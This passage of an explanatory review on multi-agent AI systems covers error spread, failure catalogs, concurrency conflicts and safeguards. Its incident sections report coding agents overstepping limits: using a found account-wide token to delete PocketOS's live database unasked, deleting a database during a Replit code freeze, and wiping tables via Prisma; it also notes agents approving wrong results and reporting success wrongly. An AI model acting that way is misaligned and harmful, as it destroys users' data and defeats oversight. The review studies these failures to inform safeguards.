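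Results from other comparisons seem to favor a coordinator. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team layouts across 260 configurations. They report by what factor each layout multiplied the errors found in the records of its runs, relative to a single agent:

| Layout | How the agents work | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separately, with their results combined at the end | 17.2 |
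| Decentralized | By exchanging messages with each other | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator and with each other | 5.1 |
| Centralized | Through an orchestrator | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for the centralized layout to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before they enter the final result. The agents in the independent layout exchange no messages, so they can't have misled each other, but nothing checks their work. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a coordinator contains most errors from a single worker but spreads its own to every agent.

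The error amplification factors are questionable. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658). *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows mathematically that if n agents work on separate subtasks and fail independently, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. For four agents that each fail 10 percent of the time, the factor is 3.4. A factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. Either the errors were not independent, or counting errors in records measures something other than the risk of failure.

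*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) later compared five layouts, using the same model, tools and prompts, on forecasts of 100 events from a prediction market. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two layouts differed significantly. With 100 questions, the test could have missed real differences, and it measured forecasts, not the spread of errors. But it does address a common weakness of such comparisons, in which a change of layout often also changes what information the agents receive. For example, the deciding agent in the flat layout receives a copy of the evidence that its sequential counterpart never gets, so the layout's success shows the value of that copy more than the value of its shape.

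### Errors that agents share

Agents can make the same mistake without passing it to one another. Suppose three agents each misjudge 10 percent of refunds, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. But suppose half of each agent's errors come from cases that mislead all three, such as an ambiguous rule about half-broken orders. Each agent is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong in 5.8 percent of cases.

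Agents built on the same model are especially likely to respond alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each could request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The agents in a group all saw the same random number in their prompts in one version, and different numbers in another. With one model, the different numbers hardly changed the total number of requests for A, but they varied the choices within groups enough that nine of 24 groups finished every job.

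A shared source has a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all agents received, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. The same kind of error at one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the layout where all agents exchange messages, but only from 34 to 28 percent in one with rounds of feedback.

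A vote among the four refund agents would therefore do little about a wrong price in the order system. Rereading the record would not help if all four misunderstand the same refund rule. To catch that mistake, the shop needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as a fixed limit on the refund amount or review by a clerk.

### A catalog of failures in agent teams

Before researchers injected faults into agent teams, they learned about failures mostly by reading logs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a list of 14 failure modes, this way in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The current version of their dataset has 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. Human experts who applied the list agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model labeled the full collection, and its kappa with the experts was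 0.77.

The 14 modes fall into three categories. Earlier versions of the paper give different shares, and these are the current ones:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's instructions, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting from the task, not asking for clarification |
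| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, approving a wrong result |

Withheld information accounts for only 0.8 percent, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 percent. The logs come mostly from programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks in test environments, where few messages go missing, so these small shares don't show that communication is safe.

The label "misalignment between agents" also covers more than misunderstandings. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 logs with this label and found 39 cases in which one agent clearly failed to take account of what another knew or intended. They had already excluded 258 logs from one framework, in which the "partner" was only a program that ran code.

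The models in the dataset, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are now old, but checking is still a notable problem with newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare failed and successful runs, and found that they differed most in how often an agent approved a wrong result. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent, so runs often succeeded despite a bad check. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted the failures of teams built on a single model into 16 themes. In many of these, an agent doesn't confirm details with its partner, for example before stating a count that turns out to be wrong or moving through a maze.

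The shares of the other categories vary by test. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs on several benchmarks and found that failures between agents were less prominent in a customer service test than elsewhere. Some failure modes can't occur in certain systems. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents that each keep a private history can't lose a shared one, but they have problems that MAST doesn't list, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability they need.

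Failure labels from language models also need caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers along with the correct ones, and they disagreed about why the runs had failed. The MAST shares are most useful as a guide to what can go wrong, since a team's own agents may fail in quite different proportions.

### Who checks the whole result

Agents sometimes leave a check undone because it isn't part of any agent's task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor.

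The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With three of the five models, the team's program caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's performance is therefore hard to predict from how the model does alone or in a team on another task.

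Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. A programmer agent that has finished its own module may never run the whole program, or it may run it, see that patients would go untreated, and leave the problem to someone else. Leaving it can be sensible for a single agent, because agents that change work outside their assignment also cause problems.

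To test the explanation, a language model checked the logs for three behaviors: whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the share of sepsis cases caught. Adjusting for the three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The labeling model had access to each run's final result, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence. For the recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

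The attempted remedies give stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the result. They first added a group chat, then required special reviewers, the other programmers or the manager to approve each piece of work. None of these changes reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the right to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15. Combining the two raised it by 32 and was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

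The specification seems to work differently from the lead. Agents that had it did not test the program more often or notice more harm, so it probably made them more cautious within their own modules. For the refund service, the equivalent would be a written rule that no refund may exceed the value of the damaged goods, plus one agent responsible for comparing the payment with the whole order and authorized to stop the payment.

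### Agents that serve different people

A lead is harder to appoint when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served them all. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Teams whose agents could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In the computing budget setting, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator.

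In larger teams, many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents sharing the budget, 66 percent acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the lead was instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

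Agents at the clinic often had the necessary facts but did not act on them. When the facts came in over several calls, some agent held every fact about the urgency of the case for 80 percent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Opus 5 teams without direct messaging did better than those with it, probably helped by the patient notes that all agents could read. Clearer instructions raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent reached with a coordinator. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

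Agents often placed group orders without having read a relevant message that had been delivered to them. One user had a special wish, such as ordering only a side dish, and in 94 to 99 percent of completed orders somebody had sent it to the agent that placed the order. But the message was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, and in the others it was waiting unread. Agents honored the wish in 56 to 68 percent of orders when they had the message in context, and in 19 to 36 percent when they didn't.

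Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and let only a lead agent check out. Of these, 47.4 percent succeeded, about the same as the 45.5 percent in a plain rerun. When the ordering software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 percent succeeded. A lead gives agents direction, but these agents had failed because they acted too soon.

A fix in the shared software also works for agents the shop doesn't control. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organization can impose rules on all of its own agents, but not on the other organizations' agents they deal with. The shop can appoint a lead for its four refund agents, but not for an agent that a customer sends to negotiate. Its refund system can still hold a payment until the payment agent has read the customer's latest message.

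## Agents changing the same data at the same time

The payment agent can act on old information even if it has read every message, because the other agents and the shop's clerks can change the ticket database at any time. Suppose it reads in a ticket that the customer is owed 40 euros and starts preparing the refund. Meanwhile, a clerk refunds the customer by phone and notes this in the ticket. The payment agent pays a second time because it doesn't reread the ticket. This is a stale read, which means acting on a value that someone else has changed since it was read. An idempotency key doesn't prevent the second payment, because the clerk's payment had a different key.

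In a lost update, one agent's save erases another agent's change. Suppose an intake agent and a records agent open the same version of a ticket. The intake agent updates the customer's address and saves. The records agent then adds the price of a lamp and saves its copy, which still has the old address. This overwrites the new address, and neither agent gets an error.

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. Khan also ran three small GPT-4o workflows 100 times each to look for stale reads. These occurred in 1 percent of runs when a planner finished before an executor started, in 35 percent when three agents worked on a ticket in overlapping turns, and in 100 percent when two agents both had to read a document before either changed it. These rates follow from how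 Khan designed the workflows, so they don't show how common stale reads are in practice.

### Why agents are more exposed than databases

Databases have had to deal with both problems for decades, but their transactions usually take milliseconds. An agent may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it. If others change a value at random at an average rate r, the probability that it has changed after a time t is

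1 − e^(−rt).

Suppose a ticket changes once every five minutes on average. A transaction that takes ten milliseconds has a 0.003 percent chance of working with an outdated ticket, while an agent that takes a minute has an 18 percent chance.

Agents also read widely, searching whole code repositories or listing everything in a system before they decide what matters. If a decision draws on ten tickets that change independently at this rate, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is out of date after a minute. Many of those changes will be irrelevant to the decision, but software that only compares versions can't filter them out.

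Agents often act on live systems that nobody can copy. A database can keep a transaction's changes private until the transaction is complete, and discard them if there is a conflict. But an agent repairing a running service has to change the service itself and observe the result before it can continue.

### The trial copy with the bad software

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that involved all of this, on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs software on groups of machines. Each service ran from an image, a packaged version of its software. A faulty update had put a bad image on three services, geo, profile and reservation. A repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. A second agent had to prepare a trial copy of geo, using whatever image geo was running, so that the copy could later take a small share of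 the traffic.

| Time | Event | What was now out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The bad image is on three services | |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists all services and finds the three | |
| 4.5 s | The copying agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one | |
| 6.1 s | The copying agent creates the trial copy with the bad image | The repair agent's list |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent restores the correct image on the three services | The copying agent's value for geo's image |

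Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image. The copy wasn't running yet, so it wouldn't have set off an alarm until it received customers' traffic.

This could not have happened if the agents had worked one at a time. If the repair agent had gone first, the copying agent would have copied the correct image. If the copying agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four bad images instead of three and fixed them all.

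Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if it is equivalent to running the same tasks one after another in some order. Each agent must see what it would have seen in that order, and the final data must be the same. Different orders may give different results that all count as correct. The run with the trial copy was not serializable, because either order would have left it with the correct image.

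Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way, since every step was correct when the agent took it. This holds for the steps in the table, but the repair agent's closing check listed the new trial copy, and the agent dismissed it as outside its task. A more thorough agent might have looked at the image.

### Working separately

The simplest remedy is to run one agent at a time. This gives up the time saved by parallel work, but that saving is often small. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without the ability to start parallel subagents. Parallel work used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, depending on the agent, and took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and test. But on the largest tasks, it raised the share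 of passed checks by about 4 percentage points on average.

Another approach gives each agent its own files to change. This prevents most lost updates, but not stale reads. In the Kubernetes case, the two agents never changed the same object, but the result was still wrong. Agents may also edit files outside their assignments, such as a file that several parts of a program use. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) therefore uses a method that checks, when an agent saves a file, whether what the agent has seen is still current.

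Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them later, as programmers do with the version-control system Git. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compared this with a shared workspace in which a manager agent assigned each agent different files and warned the agents not to interfere with each other. The table shows the scores, in percent, on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the code of a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries.

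| | One agent | Shared workspace | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The team in the shared workspace did worse than a single agent on PaperBench, where it is harder to know in advance which files depend on each other. The team scored best on both tests when its agents worked in separate copies, but this cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took 15 percent longer than the single agent on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, partly because the merges still had to happen one after another.

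When Git merges two agents' work, it detects changes to the same lines, but not when one agent renames a function while the other writes code that uses the old name. *AgentRoom* (2026) uses data structures that merge edits automatically and guarantee that all copies become identical once they have received the same edits. The result can still be wrong, because the merged code would contain both the renamed function and the call to its old name. Merging also requires separate copies, which agents can't make of a live cluster or a payment account.

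### Locking, and aborting and retrying

Databases usually achieve serializability in one of two ways. One is locking, in which a program reserves data before using it and keeps the reservation until it finishes. Several programs may read the same data at once, but none can change data that another has reserved.

When Lyu and colleagues replayed the Kubernetes case with locks, both agents read widely at the start and so locked much of the cluster. The repair agent then had to change geo, which the copying agent had locked, while the copying agent had to add a service to the list that the repair agent had locked. After about 16 seconds they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software cancelled the copying agent's work and made it start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

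With abort and retry, agents work without reserving data, and the software checks for conflicts before it accepts their work. The repair agent finished first. It had changed all three services after the copying agent read them, so the software rejected the copying agent's work, which wasted about 32 seconds of effort. The run took 63.7 seconds. Only one value in the copying agent's work was wrong, but the software could not detect that.

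### Notifying the agent and letting it repair

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses the model's understanding of its task to avoid this waste. It works as follows:

1. CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. The result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in this order.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents ranked before it and hides those of agents ranked after it.
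3. If an earlier-ranked agent later changes something that the agent has already read, CoAgent sends the agent a notification with the new value. The model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the actions that depended on the old value.
4. If two changes to the same data arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the misplaced one and applies both in the right order. For this, every tool that makes a change must come with a compensating action.

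Without a fixed ranking, notifications could go on forever. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Each change makes the other agent's result outdated, so both would keep correcting their values. With a ranking, only the later agent receives notifications, so it corrects its value once and stops.

In the Kubernetes case, CoAgent notified the copying agent when the repair agent restored geo's image. The copying agent read the image again and corrected the trial copy with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. The rest of its work stayed as it was.

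Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on five pairs of tasks from simulated office work and five from cluster maintenance, with ten trials per pair. The table gives the average speed over all ten pairs and the results for the Kubernetes case.

| Method | Speed relative to one at a time | Time in the Kubernetes case | Trial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Wrong |
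| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Correct |

Uncoordinated agents got 13 percent of trials right. Locking was correct far more often, but it averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was hardly faster than running one agent at a time. Abort and retry was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens and stayed within 5 percent of the correctness of one-at-a-time runs. Parallel work could have sped up these tasks by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and CoAgent achieved most of that speedup.

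The original tasks didn't conflict, so the researchers wrote a conflicting second task for each one. The 13 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in real work. The researchers also tested only two agents at a time and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Frequent conflicts also made abort and retry look wasteful. In Khan's experiment with GPT-4o mini, the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of attempts that the software aborted, and stayed below 15 percent as long as it aborted no more than about one attempt in seven. Khan's agents also lost only one short piece of work per abort, while the agents in the CoAgent tests had to restart their whole task. If the refund agents rarely work on the same ticket, a version check before each save may be enough.

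### What CoAgent assumes about the model

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable under three assumptions about each agent. First, it succeeds at its task when it works alone. Second, it acts only through tools that declare what they read and change, and it deals with each notification before its next action. Third, when it receives a notification, it correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, then repairs exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

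The last assumption failed in five of the 100 trials because the model received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The proof covers only agents that judge correctly, so it didn't apply to those trials. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, but they didn't test any on these pairs.

Getting agents to declare everything they read is also hard. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that infers what agents have read from their network traffic. According to Lyu and colleagues, it could not detect 74 percent of reads in one set of programming tasks. CoAgent avoids this problem by replacing the agent's free access to the command line with special tools, which a second agent writes as needed. After 71 maintenance tasks, the second agent had written 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, all of which could be undone.

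CoAgent can't undo a payment or an email, so it delays such actions until all agents ranked earlier have finished. In the refund service, the payment agent could prepare refunds in parallel with other work but might have to wait before sending the money.

A shop can also avoid relying on the model's judgment by writing down what must still be true when the agent acts. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, a different group, use the example of an agent that may refund up to 100 pounds and has proposed a refund of 80. While it waits for approval, the data may change in several ways:

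| Change | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to 90 pounds | Keeps the refund |
| The order turns out not to be defective | Sends the case back to the agent |
| The limit falls to 50 pounds | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker has already paid | Blocks the refund |

A plain version check would treat all five changes alike. The new software gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated only 15 different cases and involved no language model. The runs show that the software applies its rules correctly, but they don't test whether a shop will think of every rule it needs.

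The data can also change again in the short time between checking the conditions and acting. The system that carries out the action must therefore confirm, as it acts, that the checked data is still current. A payment provider can do this for its own records, but usually not for a refund limit stored in the shop's database.

### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures

*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader argument that many failures researchers blame on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures, caused by agents reading and changing shared data at overlapping times. The argument is limited to systems where agents share data that can change while they think. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and supports its claim with results from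 earlier studies.

Geng and Neubig's comparison is the best of this evidence because it was meant to vary only how the agents shared their workspace. It shows that separate copies help, but it doesn't show how many of the failures in the shared workspace were stale reads or lost updates.

The other results that the paper cites don't show whether parallel work causes errors. CodeR, a team of programming agents, solved 22 percent of problems with a graph of tasks and 10 percent without it. But the graph also gives the agents a plan, which could help even if they worked one at a time. MegaAgent, another multi-agent system, finished in 800 seconds with parallel work and 4,505 seconds without it, which shows only that parallel work can save time.

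Yang and colleagues get their largest figures by reinterpreting other researchers' categories. They attribute 67.1 percent of failures in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) to concurrency. *Silo-Bench* split the data for a calculation among up to 100 agents, which had to exchange information to find the answer. In 37.2 percent of the classified runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough others, and in 29.9 percent the agents gave different answers. Yang and colleagues add the two figures. But many runs had both problems, and the percentages are of all classified runs, about half of which succeeded, so the sum is not a share of failures.

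Concurrency may not have caused these problems. In Silo-Bench, each agent has its own part of the data, which the others can't change, and all agents act in synchronized rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute the problems to the agents' reasoning, because agents often had the information they needed but failed to combine it correctly. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. A rule that made agents wait for everyone might have prevented this, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but neither paper tested such a rule. Three researchers are authors of both papers.

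Yang and colleagues also attribute MAST's "misalignment between agents" category, 36.9 percent of failures in the version they cite, to stale reads and inconsistent data. But that category includes agents that drift from their task or act against their own reasoning, which can happen even when no other agent changes the data. Khan, who also favors stronger concurrency control, finds that failure lists like MAST mostly omit concurrency problems because current tests rarely make agents compete for the same data.

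Li and colleagues provide a more direct measurement. They read the logs of all 1,062 runs in which the coding agents could start subagents, and compared each with a run of the same task without subagents. They found 804 instances of failed coordination:

| Kind of problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Shared data and merging | 33.2% |
| Managing subagents after they start, such as stopping them too early | 29.0% |
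| Dividing the work | 28.5% |
| Passing on requirements and context | 9.3% |

Most problems in the first row were uncoordinated writes, which made up 26.5 percent of all instances. In one run, two subagents used the same temporary folder for their test files. One deleted and replaced the other's files, and the second continued with the wrong ones without noticing.

About a third of the coordination problems in these runs were therefore concurrency failures in the strict sense. This supports the claim that such failures are common among coding agents that share a workspace. Locks or version checks would not have fixed most of the other problems. The most common single problem, at 19.2 percent, was an agent starting so many subagents that it left too little time for the essential work. Some conflicts did no lasting harm. In one run, a subagent overwrote the main agent's program, but the main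 agent noticed, combined the two versions and passed the test.

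## Too much access and irreversible actions

If an agent's credentials allow more than its task requires, it can do great damage even when no other agent touches the data. A credential is a key, password or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. Suppose the shop's payment agent is trying out a new kind of refund on a test copy of the refund service, and the payment provider rejects the test key. The agent searches the project's files, finds an administrator's key, and uses it to try to delete the old test records and start again. But the key is for the live account, so the provider immediately deletes the shop's real payment records and their backups.

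None of these events is extraordinary, and ordinary software could have broken the chain at any of them:

| Event | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The provider rejects the test key | The harness stops the run and reports the problem to a person |
| The agent finds an administrator's key | The shop keeps no such keys in files the agent can read |
| The key allows deletion | The shop uses keys that can only send refunds |
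| The key works on the live account | The test system has no connection to the live account |
| The deletion takes effect at once | The provider waits two days, during which the shop can cancel |
| The backups disappear too | The shop keeps backups under a separate account |

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts that agree on the main events. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a command to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's API carried out the command at once, although the same deletion through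 its website would have waited 48 hours.

The only account of how the agent got to that point comes from the founder. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That answer is weak evidence, because a model generates such an explanation after the event and may produce one that is plausible but inaccurate.

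Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane writes that he created it to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that it was an account-wide token, the broadest kind, and that narrower ones existed, down to a single project and environment. They are probably describing the same token, with Crane explaining its purpose and Railway its permissions.

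Railway's reply only partly contradicts Crane's claim about limits. Project tokens are restricted in where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any way to restrict them to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A project token for the live system might therefore still have been able to delete the database. Abdelwahab also concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

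They also disagreed about the backups. Crane thought they had been deleted with the volume, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so he restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the companies rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab said that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters.

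Railway then recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and it delays the deletion of backups.

### A live database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

In July 2026, a developer gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to run "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma may need a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes before each use. The agent entered the live database's address for the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

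Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, lists losses including nearly 130 entries about software tools, user accounts and reviews. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from an outdated set of files, so it did not recreate the tables for blog posts and access keys, even as empty tables. The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. All these details come from the developer's own Reddit post.

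Prisma accepts much of the blame. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow this, so the user has to enter an address by hand. The tool then wipes whatever database is at that address without asking. The documentation could only warn users not to enter the live database's address. Prisma 8 instead compares two stored descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. The article promotes this new version, but its account of the danger is credible because the fault was in Madden's own company's product.

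### Replit, July 2025

A year earlier, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze. The agent had been told repeatedly not to change anything, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's report that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

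The agent therefore had the freeze instruction in its context but could still write to the database. If the freeze had also removed its write access, the same command would have failed. The founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had told him the data couldn't be restored, but that a rollback restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

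### The Swedish television season, October 2026

An AI agent probably did not cause the best-known deletion of autumn 2026. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, October 14, 2026) summarized a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The newspaper's sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

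TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. TV4's finding is one party's account, but the claim that an agent was involved rests on unnamed sources, so the case shouldn't count as an agent failure. It does show that a single deletion can destroy months of work, even without an agent, if the backup fails.

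### What collections of incidents can show

Four cases can show how such losses happen but not how often. Larger collections can't show how often either, though their figures are easy to misread as failure rates. For the Agent Incident Registry, a collection made specifically for agents, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicate reports and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself. Of those records, 81 (24 percent) involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. In the others, someone had typically shown only that harm was possible.

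The share with harm depends mainly on how the events became public, as the figures for all 487 records show:

| Kind of record | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempted attacks in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 |

The 24 percent would fall to 19 percent if researchers published another 100 demonstrations in which an agent acted but nobody was harmed, even though the agents in use would be as dangerous as before. The figure rose from 24 to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

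A failure rate is the number of runs with a failure divided by the total number of runs, which nobody has counted. If the 81 harmful events came from 10 million runs, about one run in 123,000 did harm, but if they came from 10 billion, about one in 123 million did. The number of harmful events is also uncertain, because companies don't disclose every failure and one record can cover many victims.

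The registry can't show whether safeguards work either. Only 8 percent of its records about agents that needed approval for their actions involved harm, compared with 54 percent for fully autonomous agents, but this gap may reflect the kinds of records in each group. The approval group contained one attack in real use and one accidental failure, while the autonomous group contained 33 such records. The rest of the approval group consisted of vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the safeguards.

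Other collections have similar gaps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two general collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They compared 16 entries from one with 20 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected, and 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents.

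First reports can also stay in a collection after better information appears. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry, lists "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups, which matches Crane's account from before the recovery.

Collections are more useful for finding failures that a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake, as the agents at PocketOS and Replit did.

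### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The shop can limit what a credential allows, where it works and how long it lasts. For example, the payment agent could receive a key that expires after an hour and only allows refunds on existing orders. The agent could not use this key to delete payment records, even if it tried.

Making keys expire quickly helps mainly against forgotten keys, like the one in PocketOS's files. It does little against an agent that misuses a key while it is valid, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Narrow permissions also can't prevent mistakes within the task, because an agent that may send refunds may send the wrong amount. If a provider doesn't offer keys that allow refunds but not deletions, the shop has to run its own software between the agent and the provider. This software holds the broad key and accepts only refund requests from the agent.

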